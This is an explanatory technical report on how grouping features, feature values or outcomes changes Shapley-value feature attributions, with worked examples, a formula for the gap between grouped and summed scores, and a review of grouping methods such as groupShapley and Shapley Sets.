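# How feature attributions change when features, values or outcomes are grouped differently

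## What is a feature attribution, and what can be grouped?

A feature attribution divides a predictive model's output for a single case among the model's inputs, or features, giving each a number. For example, a bank's loan model might use an applicant's income, age and debt to estimate the chance of repayment. If the average applicant scores 50% and a particular applicant scores 80%, an attribution might assign 17 points of the 30-point difference to income, 13 to debt and none to age. Applicants want these numbers so they can contest a refusal, auditors look for signs that a model relies on age or race, and engineers use them to find faults.

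Before computing an attribution, we have to decide what counts as one feature. Income and debt can stay separate or be combined into "finances". Age can be a number of years or one of three bands. We also have to decide what to compare the output with, since a medical model's prediction of "flu" means something different when compared with "a cold" than with every other illness. Because of how they work, many attribution methods give different numbers, rankings or even signs when these decisions change, even though the model stays the same. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which most practitioners compute with SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017).

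### The value function

Dividing a model's output among its features requires knowing what the output would be if some features were missing. The value function v(S) gives the output assigned to each set S of features when only the values in S are known. With no features, v(∅) is the baseline, usually the average output. With all of them, v is the model's actual output. For any other set, whoever computes v(S) has to fill in the missing values. The loan model, for example, needs an income, an age and a debt to return anything, so computing v({income}) requires supplying an age and a debt.

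*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) lists two ways of doing so as by far the most popular. The conditional version averages the model's output over people who share the applicant's known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here f is the model, x is the applicant and X is a random person from the data. The marginal version averages over everyone, after overwriting each person's values for the features in S with the applicant's:

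v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The two versions agree when the features are independent, but real features seldom are, and then the choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a model uses only debt, and outputs 80% for low debt and 40% for high debt. Half the people in the data have low debt, so the baseline is 60%. Half have a high income, and four in five of those have low debt. For an applicant with a high income and low debt, the marginal version leaves v({income}) at 60%, because it draws debts from the whole population. The conditional version draws debts from high earners only, so v({income}) rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. The conditional version therefore gives income some credit, even though the model never uses it.

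Lundberg and Lee defined v(S) as the conditional expectation, but the estimation method they proposed computes the marginal expectation, as Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) point out in *shapr*. The marginal version is still widely used because it is much simpler to compute and easy-to-use software exists. But it runs the model on people who could hardly exist, such as an eighteen-year-old with a surgeon's salary, and the output for such people means little.

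The choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on whether one wants to explain the model or learn about the world that produced the data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared the two on two tasks in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* For a model of loan default, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and then reset the top features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking, as expected, because changing a feature the model ignores cannot lower an applicant's predicted risk. The other task used gene measurements from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000. There the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because it spread credit to correlated genes that the fitted model had left out.

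### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised his value in the early 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its players. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines it through random orders. The players join the group one by one in a random order, and a player's value is the average rise in the group's winnings when that player joins, taken over all possible orders. In a feature attribution, the features are the players and v(S) takes the place of the winnings.

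We can show the calculation for the applicant with a score of 80% using only income and debt, because age adds nothing in this example. Let v(∅) = 50, v({income}) = 60, v({debt}) = 56 and v({income, debt}) = 80. The two features can be added in only two orders, income first or debt first.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 60 − 50 = 10 | 80 − 60 = 20 |
| Debt, then income | 80 − 56 = 24 | 56 − 50 = 6 |
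| Average | 17 | 13 |

With more features the orders multiply, but many of them repeat the same comparison. The usual formula collects the repeats. For feature i, in a set N of n features,

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i, and the second is what i adds to S. With two features, both weights are 1/2. With three, the weights are 1/3 for adding i to nothing, 1/6 for adding it to either one of the others, and 1/3 for adding it to both. Merging two features changes the weights because they depend on n, which the merge reduces.

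Shapley's rule has four properties that people want in a fair division. Efficiency means that the scores sum to the output minus the baseline, as in 17 + 13 = 80 − 50. Symmetry means that two features that add the same amount to every set receive equal scores. The null-player property means that a feature that adds nothing to any set receives a score of zero. Linearity means that if an output is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for those two. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, restate Shapley's proof that only one rule has all four properties.

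These properties determine a unique attribution for each choice of v, so different choices can give different attributions. In the example model that uses only debt, income is a null player under the marginal version and gets zero. Under the conditional version it is not a null player, because v({income}) exceeds the baseline by 12 points. Averaging over the two orders then gives income 6 points and debt 14.

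The order of adding features mattered in the table because income and debt interact. Income alone raises the score by 10 points and debt alone by 6, but together they raise it by 30. The other 14 points appear only when both are present, and the Shapley value splits them equally, giving 10 + 7 to income and 6 + 7 to debt. In an extreme case, the whole effect comes from the interaction, as with a deposit box that opens only with two keys. Sarpong and Commey use the model f = x₁ × x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a reference case where both are 0. Changing one feature alone leaves the output at 0, and changing both raises it to 1, so each feature scores 1/2. This equal split is a convention for sharing an effect that belongs to the pair, and it depends on the reference case. If the reference case is x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, only the second feature has changed, so it scores 1 and the first scores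 0.

### Merging features, values or outcomes

A partition is a division into groups that do not overlap and leave nothing out. A partition of the features might put income and debt in a group called "finances" and leave age on its own. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) divides the 23 features of a car-insurance model into personal information, track record and facts about the car. Some groups are fairly obvious from what the features measure. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives an example from credit scoring, where one feature counts payments less than three months overdue and another counts those overdue for longer. Pixels in images are commonly grouped because removing just one rarely changes a prediction meaningfully (*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, 2023).

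A group of features can be scored in two ways. The grouped Shapley value treats the whole group as a single player and applies Shapley's formula to the groups. The summed Shapley value is the total of the group members' scores, with each feature scored separately. Neither method changes the model's input or prediction.

Merging the values of one feature leaves the number of features the same, but "knowing the applicant's age" now means knowing only an age band. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model to predict income, froze its parameters, and then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a band. With three bands of roughly equal population, everyone aged 44 to 90 was treated as 67. This changed the model's input and occasionally its prediction. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature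 Representation*, describe why a lender might like the result. A 30-year-old stands out among older applicants, so age scores high in the explanation of her refusal. If she is instead placed in an "under 50" band with most of the other applicants, her age no longer stands out and can score lower.

Merging outcomes changes the quantity that the attribution divides. Suppose a diagnostic model gives a patient a 30% chance of flu, 50% of a cold and 20% of pneumonia, and learning that the patient has a fever changes these to 36%, 14% and 50%. If cold and pneumonia are merged into "not flu", the fever counts slightly towards flu, whose probability rises by 6 points. *Shapley in Context* (2026) also describes explaining the difference between two classes. The probability of flu minus that of a cold rises by 42 points, while flu minus pneumonia falls by 24. The fever's score for flu can therefore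 be slightly positive, strongly positive or negative, depending on what flu is compared with.

On the probability scale, the attributions for separate outcomes add up to the attribution for the merged outcome. The fever lowers the probability of "cold" by 36 points and raises that of "pneumonia" by 30, so it lowers that of "not flu" by 6. Shapley values add up in the same way for any number of features because they are linear. Other scales lack this property, including the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. With many classes, some merging is hard to avoid. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, doubt that anyone learns much from the evidence for one disease against a hundred thousand others. They propose narrowing down in steps, for instance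 by first explaining why the prediction is a viral disease rather than a bacterial one.

### Summing to the output and adding up under merging

Shapley values satisfy efficiency, which means that all the scores together equal the output minus the baseline. They are not additive under merging, which would require a merged group's score to always equal the sum of its members' separate scores. Merging features can therefore change their combined score, even though Shapley values "add up" to the total.

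One of Shapley's own examples shows that grouping players can change how much they receive. Two people each own a right glove, a third owns a left glove, and a pair is worth a dollar. Someone with a right glove adds a dollar only by arriving after the left glove and before the other right glove, which happens in one of the six possible orders. Each right-glove owner therefore receives about 0.167, as Shapley lists in his table of values, and the left-glove owner receives the other 0.667. If the two right-glove owners act as one player, there are only two players, and whichever arrives last completes the pair, so each receives 0.5. Acting jointly raises the right-glove owners' combined share from 0.333 to 0.5, although the gloves and the price are the same.

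The same arithmetic applies to a loan model that outputs 1 for anyone over 25 who has a high income or no debt, and 0 for everyone else. Take an applicant who meets all three conditions and a reference applicant who meets none. Age corresponds to the left glove, and income and debt to the two right gloves.

| Method | Age | Finances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3 | 1 |
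| Grouped Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A reader would conclude from the top row that age counted twice as much as finances, but from the bottom row that they counted equally. Both rows sum to 1, as efficiency requires, so checking the totals won't reveal the change. Efficiency applies to each version separately and doesn't constrain how the shares with three features relate to the shares with two.

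A method can also fail by giving a group the sum of its members' scores when that sum doesn't match the change in the output. One such method multiplies the rate at which the output changes with each feature by the feature's distance from the reference case. For x₁ × x₂, with both features equal to 1 and a reference of 0, each rate and distance is 1, so each feature scores 1. If the two features move together as a group, the output changes at a rate of 2, so the group scores 2. This equals the sum of its members' scores, but the output has risen by only 1 from the reference case.

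## Why does merging features change their Shapley values?

The Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features involved, and a merged group counts as one feature. If three features share an effect and two of them merge, the effect is split two ways instead of three, so the pair's combined share drops from two thirds to one half. An exact formula for this change requires separating the joint effects from the rest of the output.

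### Interaction terms

The loan applicant's 30 points came from income alone, debt alone and the two together. Any value function comes apart in the same way. Write m(T) for the part of v that appears only when all the features in T are present. The value of a set S is then the sum of the terms for all the sets inside it:

v(S) = Σ over all T ⊆ S of m(T)

To find the terms, start with the smallest sets. The term for the empty set is the baseline, v(∅), which no feature shares. For each larger set, take v(T) and subtract everything that the smaller sets inside T already account for:

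m(T) = v(T) − Σ over all R ⊊ T of m(R)

Each subtraction has only one answer, so every value function has exactly one set of interaction terms. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, and *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value* (Besner, 2021) traces them to a 1959 work by the economist John Harsanyi.

A term can be negative. In the loan model that required age over 25 and either a high income or no debt, age and income together are worth 1, and so are age and debt. All three together are worth only 1, so the three-way term is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. It cancels the double counting that occurs because either income or debt can satisfy the second requirement.

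Suppose a model outputs 3x₃ + 12x₁x₂x₃, and every feature equals 1 in the case being explained and 0 in the reference case. Feature 3 adds 3 by itself, and the three features add another 12 only when all are present. The only nonzero terms are m({3}) = 3 and m({1,2,3}) = 12, so the output for the case being explained is 15.

### How the Shapley value shares each term

Consider one interaction term on its own, as if it were the whole game. A feature outside T never adds anything, so by the null-player property it scores zero. The features in T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they score the same. Efficiency makes their scores sum to m(T), which leaves m(T)/|T| for each. Linearity then allows us to add up the shares from all the terms:

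φᵢ = Σ over all T containing i of m(T) / |T|

In the example, features 1 and 2 each score 12/3 = 4, and feature 3 scores 3 + 4 = 7. Features 1 and 2 together score 8, one more than feature 3.

*Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) places the Shapley value in a larger family, the Harsanyi set, whose members divide the same terms using different weights. In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) object to equal shares when one feature must change before another can have an effect. In their example, a loan applicant opens a checking account and clears a poor credit history. They argue that if the joint effect begins only once the account exists, the account deserves more than half of it. Their method breaks each change into small steps and treats them as players. On a German credit data set, considering the paths these steps form changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases.

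### What a merge does to the terms

When features 1 and 2 are merged into a group G, the value of a set of groups is v of all the features inside them. A term m(T) is therefore included when every group that contains a member of T is present. Terms whose features belong to the same groups are included together, so they add up to one term. For instance, the terms for {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3} become a single term for G and feature 3. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2025) proves this for one merged group. Merging one group after another extends the result to any partition.

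The interaction terms thus merge exactly, and the grouping affects only how they are shared among the players. In the example, feature 3 still receives the 3 points, while the 12 points are now split between two players, who receive 6 each.

| Method | Features 1 and 2 | Feature 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley value | 4 + 4 = 8 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 15 |
| Grouped Shapley value | 6 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 15 |

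The order has reversed, although both calculations are correct.

### The gap formula

For each term, a group's summed Shapley value includes one share for every member of T that it contains, or |T∩G|/|T| of the term. Its grouped Shapley value includes one share out of the number of groups that T touches. Subtracting gives the gap:

grouped value of G − summed value of G = Σ over all T that meet G of m(T) × [ 1/(number of groups T touches) − |T∩G|/|T| ]

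In the example, the bracket for {1,2,3} is 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6. Multiplying it by 12 gives −2, the drop from 8 to 6. Kępczyński and Skibski list both weights for the case where one group merges and every other feature stays single. The formula for any partition is derived here from the equal-share rule. The 3-and-12 example and the other calculations below that apply the formula are also original to this report.

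The formula holds for any value function. For example, *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) applies Shapley's rule to a model's predictive performance instead of a single prediction, and the same gap can arise there.

Many terms cancel. If T lies entirely inside G, the group receives all of T's contribution either way, so the bracket is 1 − 1 = 0. If T has one feature in G and one in another group, the bracket is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. More generally, a term cancels whenever T has the same number of features in each group it touches. A gap therefore requires an uneven split, which is possible only for **an interaction of three or more features**, with at least two in one group and at least one in another.

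Kępczyński and Skibski give an example with only pairwise interactions: a network with weighted links, where the value of a set of nodes is the total weight of the links between them. In this network, a group's merged score always equals the sum of its members' scores. The same holds for a predictive model built only from single-feature and pairwise effects, provided that v is the marginal version. Besner covers another case, in which two players share no interaction term. Merging them leaves every other player's score unchanged, and the merged player receives the sum of their two scores.

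But a group's summed and merged scores can be equal even when its members depend on each other. Suppose A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. Kępczyński and Skibski point out that the groups {A,B} and {A,C} both score 1, whether summed or merged. Yet removing A and C stops all production, while removing A and B stops only half of it. Their measure, the Union Shapley value, counts one share of each term, no matter how many of the group's members the term involves, so {A,B} scores 1/2 and {A,C} scores 1.

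The direction of the gap is easy to predict when only one group merges. If T has t features, q of them in G, then it touches t − q + 1 groups, and the bracket becomes

−(q − 1)(t − q) / [ t(t − q + 1) ]

This is never positive, so positive terms can only lower the merged group's score relative to the sum, and negative terms can only raise it. The right-glove owners gained by acting together because the three-way term was −1, and −1 × (−1/6) added 1/6 to their combined 1/3. The losses can be much larger than in the 3-and-12 example. If 100 features share a single positive interaction, a group of 90 receives 90% of it when the features are scored separately and their scores added, but only 1/11, about 9%, when they are merged.

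When several groups of features are each merged at once, a group loses credit from a positive term if it contains more of the term's features than the average group with features in that term, and gains credit if it contains fewer.

### Interactions that come from correlation

The interaction terms are those of v, which can differ from the model's. A linear model adds up its features with fixed weights, so under the marginal version of v, each feature adds the same amount whatever else is known, and there are no interactions and no gap. The same is true of the conditional version if the features are independent, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows for normally distributed inputs.

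Correlation changes this, because knowing one feature then gives information about the others. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) works through the model x₁ + x₂, where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Given x₁, the expected value of x₂ is ρx₁, so v({1}) = (1 + ρ)x₁. Likewise, v({2}) = (1 + ρ)x₂. When both are known, v is x₁ + x₂, so the interaction term is −ρ(x₁ + x₂), which removes what the two single terms counted twice.

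Three correlated features can produce a gap, though two can't. Chen and colleagues explain the output of the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ when all three features equal 1 and their averages are 0. With independent features, the Shapley values are 1, 2 and 3. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.5, an unknown feature has an expected value of 0.5 when one other feature is known, and 2/3 when both others are.

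| Known features | v |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 5 |
| 1 and 3 | 5.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 5.67 |
| All three | 6 |

The three-way term is 6 − (5 + 5.33 + 5.67) + (3.5 + 4 + 4.5) = 2. The Shapley values are about 1.58, 2 and 2.42, so features 1 and 2 sum to 3.58. Merging them gives a single value of 3.25. The difference is 2 × (−1/6), a drop of a third of a point, even though the model only adds its features together. If features 2 and 3 were the only correlated pair, another case Chen and colleagues examine, there would be no three-way term, and merging would change nothing.

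### The joint-bargaining paradox

In a 1977 book, Harsanyi described the same effect among people: players who unite to bargain as one can receive less than they would have separately. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, reports the economists Chae and Heidhues's explanation that uniting players trade several "rights to talk" for one, which helps the outsiders. In the 3-and-12 example, merging features 1 and 2 reduces their part of the 12 points from two of three shares to one of two.

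Uniting can also help. Vidal-Puga discusses an example by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis in which players 1 and 2 unite against player 3. If 1 and 2 can earn 2.5 without player 3, each receives 39/32 separately and 40/32 when united. If they can earn only 2, each receives 109/96 separately and 108/96 when united. The worth of every other coalition is the same in both cases. By the gap formula, lowering the pair's own worth by 0.5 raises the three-way term by 0.5, from −3/8 to +1/8, which turns the gain from uniting into a loss.

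*Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* (Segal, 2003) gives the general condition for two players. Merging raises their combined score if other players reduce the complementarity between the two (the extra amount they produce together), and lowers it if other players increase that complementarity. In the 3-and-12 example, features 1 and 2 have no joint effect without feature 3 and a joint effect of 12 with it, so merging them lowers their combined score.

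One proposed remedy is to give larger groups larger shares. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) studies rules that weight each group by its number of members. In the 3-and-12 example, weights of two to one would split the 12 points into 8 and 4, which restores the summed scores of 8 and 7.

But weighting by size also counts members that contribute nothing. Suppose the only interaction were m({1,3}) = 12. Feature 2 would be irrelevant, and the separate scores would be 6, 0 and 6. Equal shares would give the group of 1 and 2 a score of 6, the same as its members' separate total, but weighting by size would give it 8. Vidal-Puga (2012), the journal version of the bargaining paper, shows that weighting by size prevents losses from uniting in convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a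 smaller one. This example is a convex game, and uniting gives the group an undeserved gain.

### Merging and splitting in voting games

In a weighted voting game, each voter has a number of votes, and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. A winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing one 0. The Shapley value, which political scientists call the Shapley–Shubik index here, measures each voter's power. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) starts with three voters who have two votes each and splits one of them into two voters with one vote each. Its examples, read in reverse, show what happens when the two small voters merge.

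| Quota | Small voters' combined power before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

With a quota of 6, all four voters must agree. The only interaction term is positive and involves all of them, so the small voters lose by merging. With a quota of 5, the two large voters need only one of the small voters, and either will do. The four-way term is −1, so merging helps the small voters. With a quota of 4, there are two three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. Merging changes the small voters' total by −1/6 through each three-way term and by +1/3 through the four-way term, so the total stays the same. Features can therefore still interact in groups of three or more even when merging some of them leaves their total unchanged.

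Aziz and colleagues also show that splitting a voter in two can at most double its power, so merging two voters can at most halve their combined power. Splitting can also reduce a voter's power, by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of voters. They prove that deciding whether a voter can gain by splitting is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

When a decision needs everyone's agreement, a voter always gains power by splitting into several voters. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (Aziz and Paterson, 2009) shows that if one of n voters splits into m + 1, its share of the power rises from 1/n to (m + 1)/(n + m). If one of two voters splits into nine, for example, its share rises from one half to nine tenths. Merging has the opposite effect, known as Harsanyi's paradox, and lowers the voters' combined share.

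The people who define a model's features can try to manipulate those features' Shapley values. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, imagine a pharmaceutical company that wants its treatments to look important in a model of patients' health. They prove that the company can't raise the treatments' total Shapley value just by shifting credit from one treatment to another, as long as the treatments' interactions with other features stay the same.

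If those interactions change, the protection fails. Their example divides the credit for new customers among search, display and email advertising. If the worth of email alone rises by 12 points and the worth of every larger combination stays the same, the sum of the Shapley values for search and email rises by 2. The grouped Shapley value of search and email would not change, because it depends only on the worth of the two together, of display alone and of all three together, though it does depend on the decision to group search with email.

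## How large is the gap in practice, and how are groups chosen?

Most people group features because Shapley values for many features take too long to compute and are hard to read, not because they want to manipulate the results. The formula for one feature's Shapley value sums over every subset of the other features, which makes 2^(M−1) terms for M features. The grouped Shapley value, which Jullum and colleagues call groupShapley, needs only 2^(G−1) terms for G groups. For 50 features in five groups, the sum shrinks from about 563 trillion terms to 16.

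Adding up the features' separate Shapley values saves no time, because they all have to be computed first. Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer these sums, which in general aren't the Shapley values of a game whose players are the groups. But summing has the advantage that a feature's own score doesn't depend on how the features are grouped.

Jullum and colleagues prove that grouped and summed values agree when the model is additive across the groups, so that features interact only with members of their own group, and the groups are independent of each other in the data. No interaction term then crosses from one group to another, and each group's value is v(G) − v(∅) by either method. Real data rarely meet both conditions, as Jullum and colleagues acknowledge. The conditions are stricter than necessary, though, since interaction terms between just two features contribute equally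 to the grouped and summed values wherever the group boundaries fall.

### The gap in simulations

To see what happens when the conditions fail, Jullum and colleagues simulated ten normally distributed features and gave every pair the same correlation, which they varied from 0 to 0.9. They split the features into three groups (of four, four and two) or five groups of two. For each of six models, they explained 100 test cases and calculated the mean absolute deviation, the average absolute difference between a group's grouped and summed values. They scaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1 to make the differences comparable.

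Three of the models were linear: one without interactions, one with products of features from the same group, and one with products of features from different groups. As the gap formula predicts for pairs, products across groups did not create a gap by themselves. Correlation created a gap even in the model without interactions, and the gap was larger with three groups than with five pairs. In a further experiment, the correlation within groups stayed at 0.87 while the correlation between groups varied. The gap was small whenever the correlation between groups was small, so strong correlation within groups does not by itself create a large gap.

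A simpler case gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose a model just adds up ten such features, and all ten equal 1 in the case being explained. The average output is 0 and this output is 10, so by symmetry each feature has a Shapley value of 1. The summed values of the three groups are then 4, 4 and 2 at every correlation. The grouped values change, as this fresh calculation with the conditional version of v shows:

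| Correlation | Each group of four | Group of two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 3.96 | 2.09 |
| 0.3 | 3.79 | 2.41 |
| 0.7 | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.38 | 3.23 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest group scores 62% more than the sum of its members. Knowing the values in any one group is then almost enough to determine the values in the other two, so whichever group comes first receives nearly all the credit. Each group comes first equally often, so the number of features in a group has little effect on its score.

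With five pairs, this example would have no gap, because the pairs are interchangeable and each scores 2 by either method. Unequal group sizes may therefore partly explain why the three groups had larger gaps in the simulations. Jullum and colleagues suggest another reason, that larger groups add more variance to the summed values.

The other three models added up the cosines of the features instead of the features themselves, and the third of these also included seven terms of the form ab + ab² + a²b, each linking two features from different groups. Jullum and colleagues report a large gap for this third model even when the features are independent, which is hard to accept. Each of the seven terms involves only two features, so if the features are independent, v has no interaction of three or more features and the exact gap is zero for any partition.

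Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the large gap between independent groups. The simulations estimated each v(S) from 1,000 random draws, so for a model with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error is at most about 1/√1000, or 0.03. The second cosine model had terms of the same form within groups, the same scaling and the same number of draws, yet it had no large gap between independent groups. One alternative explanation is a mismatch between the published formula and the code. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and rerunning the experiment would settle it. Until then, the simulations are good evidence that correlation between groups causes gaps, but not that non-linear pairwise interactions do.

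### Using the gap to find interactions

Au and colleagues call the gap the remainder. They propose using its size to measure the extent to which a model has learned interactions that involve three or more features and cross group boundaries.

A nonzero remainder means that v contains such an interaction, but the remainder can also be zero when v contains one, because terms can cancel, as in the voting game with a quota of 4.

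Au and colleagues also show how a common adjustment can reverse a ranking. Some earlier methods divide a group's score by its number of features so that large groups don't rank higher just because of their size. In one simulation, the outcome depended equally on three features, two of them in a group of six and one in a group of two. The larger group's Shapley importance was about twice the smaller group's. Dividing these relative scores of 2 and 1 by group size gives 2/6 and 1/2, so the smaller group ranks higher. The adjusted score is useful when each feature costs money to collect, but it doesn't show which group contains more information.

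### Grouping by meaning

In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas say there is no gold standard for choosing groups and suggest that it may help to explain the same prediction with several different groupings. They prefer to group features by meaning, arguing that people can understand a statement such as "the location raised the predicted price of this flat", whereas groups based on correlation often have no clear meaning.

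In their car-insurance example, grouping replaces 23 feature attributions with three, which are much easier to take in. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, estimated each customer's probability of making a claim, and the estimates averaged 27%. One customer was a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims. His personal information lowered his estimate, his track record raised it, and his car raised it somewhat.

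However, these groups don't come close to meeting the conditions for agreement. The personal information group has 13 of the listed features, while the other two groups have four each. Income is in the personal information group and the car's value is in the car information group, even though richer people tend to own more expensive cars. The example gives only the grouped values, so it doesn't show how far they differ from the sums.

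With thousands of features, people have to use groups that someone else has already defined. In a second example, Jullum and colleagues predicted inflammatory bowel disease from the activity of 22,283 genes in 127 people, using 50 published gene sets as groups. They first removed the 15,318 genes that were in none of the sets, so the grouping determined which genes the model could use as well as how to describe its predictions. The final model used 45 genes from 23 sets. The exact calculation was slow even with 23 groups, so they sampled 5,000 combinations of groups and accepted some error.

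Grouping by meaning also hides the scores of individual features. Jullum and colleagues suggest leaving a few features of special interest ungrouped and grouping the rest. But merging the other features can change the score of an ungrouped feature, as happened to feature 3 in the 3-and-12 example. An auditor who leaves race ungrouped and merges everything else may get a different score for race than with every feature separate.

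### Grouping by dependence

The best argument for grouping dependent features is that their separate scores can be unstable. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, give an example with two nearly identical features, x₁ and x₂. The models x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and 2x₁ + x₃ then make almost the same predictions for everyone. Suppose all the features average 0, and x₁ and x₂ both equal 1 for some applicant. Their marginal Shapley values are 1 and 1 in the first model and 2 and 0 in the second, but the total is 2 in both.

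Lenders in the United States have to tell rejected applicants why they were refused. A lender that retrains its model might give the same applicant a different reason, even though the data and the predictions have hardly changed.

Conditional Shapley values avoid this problem because they depend on the model's predictions for realistic people rather than on its formula. Grouping can remove the need to choose between marginal and conditional values. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the two grouped values are equal if the groups are independent, which makes the marginal ones stable too. For summed values, the proof also requires the model to be additive across the groups.

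Shapley importances can mislead when a partition separates features that carry the same information. In an experiment, Au and colleagues created two groups of ten features that were near copies of each other, plus a third group that was almost unrelated to them. The copied groups had Shapley importances of 4.12 and 4.01, and the third group had 1.54. But when they left out either of the copied groups and retrained the model, its error hardly changed, whereas leaving out the third group raised the error by 1.01. A reader of the Shapley scores might conclude that the third group should be dropped. Putting the copies into one group would avoid this mistake.

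But grouping features by dependence doesn't give a unique partition. Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated seven features. Four were based on the same number: the number itself, its square, its sine and its half, mostly with some noise added. Two were the coordinates of points near a circle, and the last was independent of the rest. Grouping the features by the maximal information coefficient, a measure of dependence that also detects curved relationships, recovered the three intended groups. Ordinary correlation with the same cut-off gave six groups, because it detected only the link between the number and its half. A different cut-off could also change the partition.

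Real groups are also seldom fully independent, so the guarantees hold only approximately. Even when groups are independent, one group can combine correlated features that a reader needs to keep apart, such as income and a neighbourhood that closely tracks race.

### Grouping by interaction

A more direct way to close the gap is to put all interacting features in the same group. Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, describe an algorithm that does this. It compares the effect of two sets of features together with the sum of their separate effects:

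| v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B) | > ε

Here v measures the change from the baseline, and ε is a small threshold. The algorithm starts by testing one feature against all the others. If the difference exceeds ε, it keeps halving the others and testing again until it finds the features responsible, which it adds to the group. This takes on the order of n log n steps for n features, far fewer than a full Shapley calculation needs.

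Once the groups are complete, every interaction lies inside one of them. A group's value therefore equals the sum of its features' separate values, and both equal the change in output from that group alone. For the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, where every feature equals 1 and the features are independent with averages of 0, the separate Shapley values are 1, 1 and 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to feature 1 and 2 to features 2 and 3 as a group. Sivill and Flach consider this more faithful to the model, because setting either feature 2 or feature 3 to zero lowers the output twice as much as setting feature 1 to zero.

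With the conditional version of v, the same procedure also groups features that depend on each other. This helps when one feature duplicates another. If the model is x₁ + x₃ and someone adds an exact copy of feature 3 to the feature list, the conditional Shapley value splits the credit for x₃ between the two copies. Feature 1 then appears twice as important as feature 3, although they looked equal before. Shapley Sets groups the copies and gives them a joint score equal to feature 1's.

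Sivill and Flach tested the method on three artificial models with seven independent features. They report an average error of zero for Shapley Sets and errors of 0.34 to 1.14 for ordinary Shapley values. This test was bound to favour their method because they defined each feature's correct score as the full value of its interacting group. For the model 2x₁x₂, with both features equal to 1, the correct score for each was 2, so the Shapley value's equal split counted as an error.

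The test with correlated features is more informative, because it compares the scores with the known coefficients of a linear formula. The advantage there was small for a linear model, with an error of 0.204 against 0.211 for conditional Shapley values. It was larger for a tree-based model trained after a duplicate feature was added, with an error of 0.074 against 0.150.

The main weakness of Shapley Sets is that its groups can become very large. For the model x₁x₂x₃, it assigns the whole output to a single group, which shows only that all three features interact. Chains of pairwise interactions also produce large groups. In the linear model with products across groups from the earlier simulations, the products connect features 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so Shapley Sets would merge all five. When the features are independent, these pairwise interactions cause no gap, so merging the features loses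 detail without improving agreement.

The result also depends on the threshold. Sivill and Flach found that their groups varied a lot when they used the conditional version of v, because it is hard to say how much correlation should count as an interaction.

### Learning the groups

Separate groups of features aren't always enough, because one feature can take part in several interactions. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) allows groups to overlap and trains a neural network to find them. It first proves that scores for individual features must fail one common test of faithfulness.

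The test starts with a blank input and inserts a set of features. If the scores are faithful, the change in the output should equal the sum of the inserted features' scores. The insertion error is the difference between the two, and the total insertion error is the sum of these errors over every possible set.

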